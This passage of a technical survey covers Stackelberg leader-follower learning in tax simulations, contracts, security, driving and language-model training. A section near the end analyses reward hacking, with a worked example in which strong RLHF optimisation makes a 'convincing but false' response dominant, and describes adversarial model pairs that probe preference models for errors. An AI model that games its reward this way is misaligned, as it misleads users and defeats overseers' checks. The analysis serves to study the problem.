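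These guarantees do not cover Q-learning followers that keep exploring at a fixed rate, because random exploration alone makes their regret grow in proportion to $T$. Q-learners can also fail to reach an equilibrium even when there is only one pure equilibrium. In a pricing simulation by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, one rule for displaying products had a single pure equilibrium between two Q-learning sellers, but the sellers reached it in only 20 of 25 runs. Under a rule the leader learned by training against Q-learners, they reached the same prices in all 25.

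### People as followers

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people respond as the theory assumes. They ran three online experiments with 20 participants each. A participant moved a cursor to choose a number $h$ while a machine chose a number $m$. A bar on the screen showed how far the participant's payoff was from its maximum, and the instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible. Participants could not see the machine's choice. The payoffs were

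$$u_{\text{person}}=-\Big(\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}\Big),\qquad u_{\text{machine}}=-\Big(\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm\Big).$$

These functions put the possible outcomes at different places on the screen:

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's payoff | Machine's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.144 | −0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.080 | −0.020 |
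| Each correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | −0.060 | −0.043 |
| Machine's best outcome | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.096 | 0.000 |

In the first experiment, the machine followed its own partial gradient at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, it stayed at its Nash action, and participants settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, it matched the person's choice almost at once, and participants settled near the Stackelberg solution with the person as leader and the machine as follower. They reached this solution because they found the best choice given how the machine reacted. If they had followed their own partial gradients, they would have stayed at the Nash equilibrium at any machine speed. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) continues this work on the machine's speed.

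In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to small shifts in its behaviour and responded optimally to that estimate. Over ten rounds of adjustment, play moved towards the third outcome in the table, which was better for the participants and worse for the machine.

In the third experiment, the machine was the leader and learned by perturbing its policy. It committed to a rule $m=Lh$, ran pairs of 20-second trials with slightly different slopes $L$, compared its own payoffs, and moved $L$ in the better direction. If a participant responds optimally, lowering $L$ from 1 to 0.9 moves their choice from 0.20 to 0.17 and raises the machine's payoff from −0.020 to −0.014. At $L=5/11$, their best choice is 0, which gives the machine its highest possible payoff.

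After ten adjustments, participants' choices had moved from the person-led solution to the machine's optimum, and the machine's payoff was statistically indistinguishable from its maximum, although the slope had not yet reached 5/11. The machine never estimated what the participants wanted. Their payoff was lower than when they led, but higher than at the Nash equilibrium.

The task was about as favourable to the theory as possible. Each person controlled one number, saw their payoff continuously and received a flat two dollars regardless of performance. With 20 people per experiment, finding no significant difference from a predicted value is also weak evidence that behaviour matched it exactly.

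## Applications in taxation, contracts, security, driving and language models

Leader-follower problems arise wherever one party sets terms and others adapt to them, as when a government taxes workers or a firm pays by results. An experimenter could test whether anticipating the followers helps by training the same leader with and without anticipation, using the same amount of computation, and letting the followers adapt to each version. None of the applied studies below does all of this. Most compare one complete system with another, so a gain may also come from a more flexible policy, better tuning or easier training.

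### Taxes on simulated workers

The best-known application is a simulated economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner to set income taxes for four or ten workers, who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner sets a marginal tax rate for every income bracket, and the workers share the revenue equally. A worker with $C$ coins who has done $L$ units of labour has utility

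$$\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L,$$

where a larger $\eta>0$ makes extra coins matter less to those who already have many. The planner maximises either the workers' average utility, with more weight on low earners, or the product of equality and productivity.

The planner and workers learn together by policy gradient. Training introduces labour costs gradually and then taxes. The tax rates are highly random at first, so the workers learn to respond to many different rates before the planner starts to optimise.

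The workers' networks take the current tax rates as an input, which makes the planner's task easier. If the planner tries a higher rate, the workers react within the same episode, so the planner's ordinary policy gradient includes the effect of their reaction. But this works only if the workers' policy is close to a best response, and, as Gerstgrasser and Parkes objected, the planner updates before the workers have converged.

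The main baseline is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the marginal rate at income $z$ to

$$\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e}.$$

Here $G(z)$ is the average welfare weight of people earning more than $z$, and $\alpha(z)$ depends on the shape of the income distribution. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. In a one-step economy with 100 workers, where the formula is optimal, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula gives.

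In the full simulation with four workers, the planner beat the Saez rates by about 8% on weighted utility and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The Saez baseline was strong because Zheng, Trott and colleagues searched for the elasticity that made the formula perform best. A standard regression estimated the elasticity at 0.87, but the best value was about 3. In a bracket with $G=0.4$ and $\alpha=2$, using 3 instead of 0.87 lowers the tax rate from 26% to 9%.

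The regression was misleading partly because the formula assumes that workers do not affect one another. In the simulation, raising the top earner's tax rate also hurt the poorest workers, because the top earner then bought less wood and stone from them. High earners also learned to alternate between years of high and low income to pay less tax. They were clearly responding to the tax system, though this does not prove that their responses were optimal.

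The comparison does not isolate the effect of anticipating the workers' reactions, because the planner also has more freedom than the Saez baseline. The planner chooses a rate for every bracket and can change the rates each year, whereas the baseline has one tuned number. A planner with the same freedom that ignored the workers' reactions would have been a better control. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), estimated the elasticity by regression and reported a 16% lead over Saez on equality times productivity. The training schedule also changed between versions, so better tuning of the baseline may explain only part of the difference between their results.

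The 2020 version also tested the planner's taxes on people, who differed from the simulated followers it had trained against. Participants recruited online played in groups of four for money. The experimenters removed trading, and they divided the bracket boundaries by three because people earned less than the trained workers. They chose one fixed tax schedule that had done well in simulation and did not retrain the planner.

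In 51 episodes with human participants, this schedule did about as well as the Saez rates on equality times productivity, so the 16% lead did not carry over. In a second batch of 60 episodes, it beat every baseline on a welfare measure that favoured poorer participants. The participants did not best-respond. They often earned less utility than the trained workers, and some trapped others in corners of the map.

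*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on whether the simulation includes all the ways people can respond, such as moving money abroad. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for that response by having several governments compete for capital. Each government leads its own households, which see its policy and then choose how much to work and save. If one government taxes capital at 30% and another at 20%, with a coupling strength of 1, the first loses 5% of its capital per period and the second gains 5%.

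Their algorithm holds each government's policy fixed for several steps while households act at every step, and it introduces competition between governments gradually. With two groups, it reduced income inequality by 5.0% and wealth inequality by 4.9%, and raised output by 4.1%, compared with independent learners. The algorithm differs from that baseline in several ways, so it is unclear which difference caused the gains. Higher welfare also does not show that each government has found its best commitment, because competing governments can all be worse off in equilibrium than if they had kept their taxes high.

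### Language models as taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces trained networks with a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One copy, the planner, sets the tax rates, and 100 others play workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. The model's weights never change, so the planner and workers learn only from the records of past results in their prompts.

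The planner waits for a fixed number of steps, a tax year, before it changes the rates. Karten and colleagues varied the length of that year and measured welfare as a share of the best achievable. The number of planner updates below is total steps divided by year length:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Planner updates | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
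| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Runs with longer years used more computation, but extra planner updates do not explain the gain, since the last row has the fewest updates. The workers apparently needed time to adapt before the planner could judge a tax schedule. In years of 128 steps, their utility stopped changing after about 120 steps, so they had settled, though not necessarily on a best response. Their prompts include advice such as working more if working less has just lowered their utility, and a worker that follows such advice can stop at a local optimum.

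When workers' utility also depended on whether they were satisfied with the tax system, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates. But a search over small changes to that schedule increased the gain to 114%, so the planner had not found the best commitment. The Saez formula also outperformed the planner in a simpler economy with three tax brackets and conventional utilities, although the paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez solutions. The experiments used only one small model, so the results may not carry over to current models.

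*TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model as the tax planner, and reports more equality without a substantial loss of productivity.

### Paying a learner by results

In a contract problem, the leader, or principal, pays a follower, or agent, according to outcomes because it cannot see how hard the agent worked. Suppose that effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, and that success is worth 5 to the principal. If the principal pays $w$ for success, the agent makes the effort when

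$$0.8w-1\ge0.2w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w\ge\tfrac53.$$

The best contract therefore lies exactly where the agent is indifferent:

| Payment for success | Agent makes the effort | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1.00 |
| 1.60 | No | 0.68 |
| 1.67 | Yes, if it breaks the tie in the principal's favour | 2.67 |
| 1.75 | Yes | 2.60 |

Paying slightly too little to induce effort is worse for the principal than paying nothing. A small margin above the minimum is enough if the agent best-responds exactly, but an agent that learns from experience may need a larger one. At a payment of 1.75, effort is worth only 0.05 more to the agent than no effort, while a single payment varies with a standard deviation of 0.7. The agent would have to try each option about 400 times before the noise in its estimate of the difference fell to 0.05.

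In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Dima Ivanov and colleagues extended such contracts to Markov decision processes, where the principal offers a new contract at every step. They proved that alternately optimising the principal's and agent's policies converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's policy is optimal from every state onwards. They also developed a deep Q-learning version and tested it on randomly generated decision trees and a game with several agents.

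A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a weaker target than the leader's best commitment to a whole policy. The principal is bound by the current contract but cannot promise a future one that it would later prefer not to offer. Such a promise can be valuable, as in the centipede game. The proof also requires the agent to best-respond, which a deep Q-learning agent does only approximately.

### Patrols and attackers

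Security was an early practical use of Stackelberg games. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software that randomised checkpoints and dog patrols. The software solved a one-shot game by mathematical programming, without reinforcement learning.

These games are usually general-sum, because attackers and defenders value targets differently. Suppose one guard protects two terminals. A successful attack on terminal 1 gives the attacker 3 and costs the defender 2, while one on terminal 2 gives the attacker 1 and costs the defender 8. Both get zero if the guard is at the attacked terminal. When the guard is at terminal 1 with probability $c$, the attacker expects $3(1-c)$ from attacking terminal 1 and $c$ from attacking terminal 2. The attacker is indifferent at $c=0.75$, so the defender might choose 0.74 to make terminal 1 the slightly better target. A defender that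 instead expects the attacker to do as much damage as possible would choose 0.20.

| Probability that the guard is at terminal 1 | Defender's payoff, attacker as described | Defender's payoff, attacker seeks most damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −0.52 | −5.92 |
| 0.20 | −1.60 | −1.60 |

Knowing the attacker's preferences cuts the defender's loss by two thirds, but being wrong about them more than triples that loss. Attacks are rare, so the defender gets little data for learning what attackers want.

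In a Markov game, the attacker can also wait and react to where the guard has been. There is little evidence that learning or planning helps the leader in this setting. In the patrolling benchmark described earlier, credible-set planning, backward induction and a method that assumed a myopic attacker all gave the leader the same payoff.

### Who yields in traffic

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *TSC*, apply the leader-follower idea to simulated self-driving vehicles that cannot communicate and have no overall leader. Each vehicle estimates the probability that it should yield to each nearby vehicle, and treats that vehicle as a leader if the probability is clearly above one half.

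The network learns these probabilities from recorded trajectories. From vehicle $i$'s point of view, a distance $d_{ij}$ is small if vehicle $j$'s path comes close to its own and crosses it. The training target for the probability that $i$ should yield to $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}+e^{-d_{ji}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the probability changes. The vehicle then bases its driving on the two neighbours with the highest probabilities.

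During training, each vehicle also predicts its leaders' next actions. Its critic uses these predictions to estimate how well the vehicle will do, but its policy does not take them as input. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues prove that if prediction errors change each one-step value estimate by at most $\varepsilon$, the follower's value is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

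They compared the system with SigmaRL, in which all vehicles choose at once, and XP-MARL, in which a central controller ranks the vehicles and passes their actions down the ranking. They also removed parts of their own system. The figures are the percentage of time steps with a collision:

| Method | Cloverleaf | Skewed intersection | On-ramp | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigmaRL | 1.67 | 6.40 | 4.28 | 5.06 |
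| XP-MARL | 0.22 | 1.66 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| TSC | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| TSC without leader-follower conditioning | 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 1.91 |
| TSC with random priorities | 0.30 | 1.62 | 1.11 | 1.79 |
| TSC using all neighbours | 1.00 | 2.92 | 0.97 | 1.87 |

The complete system had the fewest collisions in every scenario, and its average speed was the highest in three scenarios and the second highest on the bypass. Removing the leader-follower conditioning had little effect at the intersection but raised collisions nearly twentyfold on the bypass. The comparison includes only one figure per method and scenario, with no spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

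This is the most direct test of a leader-follower component among these applications, but the component is followers' knowledge of their leaders. No vehicle works out how others would respond if it committed to a different policy. The vehicles also share one policy and train to maximise their average reward, and leaders have little to gain from including the reaction term when the payoff is common.

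The system kept the lowest collision rate when the experimenters changed the number of vehicles. But all the vehicles ran the same network, so the experiment did not test how the system would perform around human drivers or another company's cars.

### Reward models and the policies that exploit them

To train a language model on human preferences, developers often first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In Stackelberg terms, the designer of the reward model is the leader and the language model is the follower. Reward hacking, where the language model finds responses that score well but that people do not want, is then a best response to a flawed reward model.

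A small example shows how a rare error can become a common one. Suppose a model can give three responses to a question. The reward model scores the first two correctly but overrates the third:

| Response | Value to people | Reward model's score | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| Convincing but false | −1 | 3 | 1% |

Training usually penalises the policy, with some weight $t$, for moving away from its starting point. Its best response is then the softmax described earlier, weighted by the starting shares. A lower $t$ means stronger optimisation:

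| Penalty weight | Share of correct responses | Share of false responses | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 73% | 9% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% | −0.96 |

Light training helps, but stronger training makes the false response dominant. If that response were correctly scored −1, training at $t=0.25$ would raise the average value to 0.99.

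The designer's payoff depends on the reward model only through what the policy does, so its partial gradient is zero and the reaction term is the whole gradient. If $\pi(y)$ is the share of response $y$ after training, $h(y)$ its value to people and $F$ the average value, the derivative of $F$ with respect to the score of $y$ is

$$\frac{\pi(y)\,\big(h(y)-F\big)}{t}.$$

At $t=0.5$ this is −0.95 for the false response. If the designer used the shares from before training instead, it would get −0.03 and greatly underestimate how much the error matters. This is a reason to collect new human judgements on the trained policy's responses.

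Training methods based on this idea assign the leader and follower roles in different ways. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) reviews several of them. PARL, one of the bilevel algorithms described earlier, optimises the reward while accounting for how the policy will adapt. In STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov et al., 2024), the policy leads and the preference model adapts to it. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, both players are policies, and the follower sees the leader's response and tries to improve on it.

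### A search for errors in preference models

Formenti and colleagues use two language models to find comparisons that a preference model gets wrong. The leader writes a response to a prompt, and the follower reads it and writes an alternative. Five separately trained preference models estimate which of the two responses people would prefer. The follower's payoff is the variance of the five estimates, and the leader's is its negative. The idea is that people should check the comparisons on which the models disagree most.

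The game is zero-sum, so it avoids the difficulties caused by partly conflicting interests. It is also easier because the follower sees the leader's actual response, so the follower's best alternative does not depend on how often the leader gives that response. When the policies are stored in tables and both players pay a penalty for leaving their starting policies, Formenti and colleagues prove that the players converge geometrically to a unique equilibrium if the follower learns faster. With neural networks, training often became unstable, and raising the learning rates gradually was not enough to prevent this. The researchers also started both players at the same learning rate and slowly increased the follower's rate relative to the leader's.

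Disagreement among the five models is a useful but imperfect sign of error. On held-out comparisons, their average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Another language model supplied the correct answers in these experiments, so errors are measured against its answers rather than people's.

The researchers flagged any comparison whose level of disagreement matched the top 10% of comparisons from the untrained pair of language models. The trained pair exceeded or met this threshold in 33.7% of its comparisons. Comparisons that were both flagged and wrong made up 9.6% of the trained pair's output and 4.4% of the untrained pair's.

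By these figures, the trained pair is better if generating comparisons uses the most resources. If human checking uses the most, the share of flagged comparisons that are errors matters more. That share was 29.7% for the trained pair and roughly 44% for the untrained pair, assuming that 10% of the untrained pair's comparisons in this smaller sample were flagged. The untrained pair also produced more errors overall, 34.3% against 19.4%. Formenti and colleagues did not test whether correcting the errors they found would improve the preference models.

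A follower trained against a fixed leader did worse on a test of following instructions than one whose leader was also learning. This suggests that a fixed leader lets the follower create disagreement in ways that make the follower's responses less useful. The trained leader's responses were also competitive with those of leaders trained directly on preferences. The judging model preferred them to those of the leader from *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* 50.7% of the time.

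### Managing an AI agent's spending

A language-model agent has to decide how much of a conversation to keep, how detailed its prompts should be and how freely to use tools. In Wang's (2026) *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, a controller, as leader, influences these choices by setting a quality target and a subsidy $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The part of the agent that carries out the task, as follower, acts as if $T$ tokens were only $(1-\alpha)T$. With a subsidy of 0.4, it treats 1,000 tokens as 600.

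In a test with 60 turns per method, the selected controller used 581 tokens per turn, 17.4% fewer than the 704 used by a cautious fixed policy. A language model rated the quality of their answers at 0.894 and 0.899 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wang notes that this does not prove equal quality.

The follower learned to imitate examples labelled by rules of thumb, so the controller learned to steer an imitator rather than an agent that plays a best response by maximising the payoff in the model. The simulator used in development was also unreliable, because its quality scores barely correlated (0.03) with those from the real system.

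After training, 80% of the follower's choices were outside the limits Wang considered safe, so Wang restricted them. This restriction may account for much of the saving. To separate its effect from that of the learned control, an experimenter could compare the controller with a fixed policy that always uses the controller's average settings, but Wang does not report such a test.

The restricted controller also failed on a different mix of tasks. On records of past agent sessions, it would have given too small a tool budget to 64% of the coding tasks that needed tools. A further repair reduced this to 1% but lowered the estimated token savings from 47% to 35%. Wang then ran the controller alongside a working system, but only to log its recommendations, so its savings in live use remain unknown.
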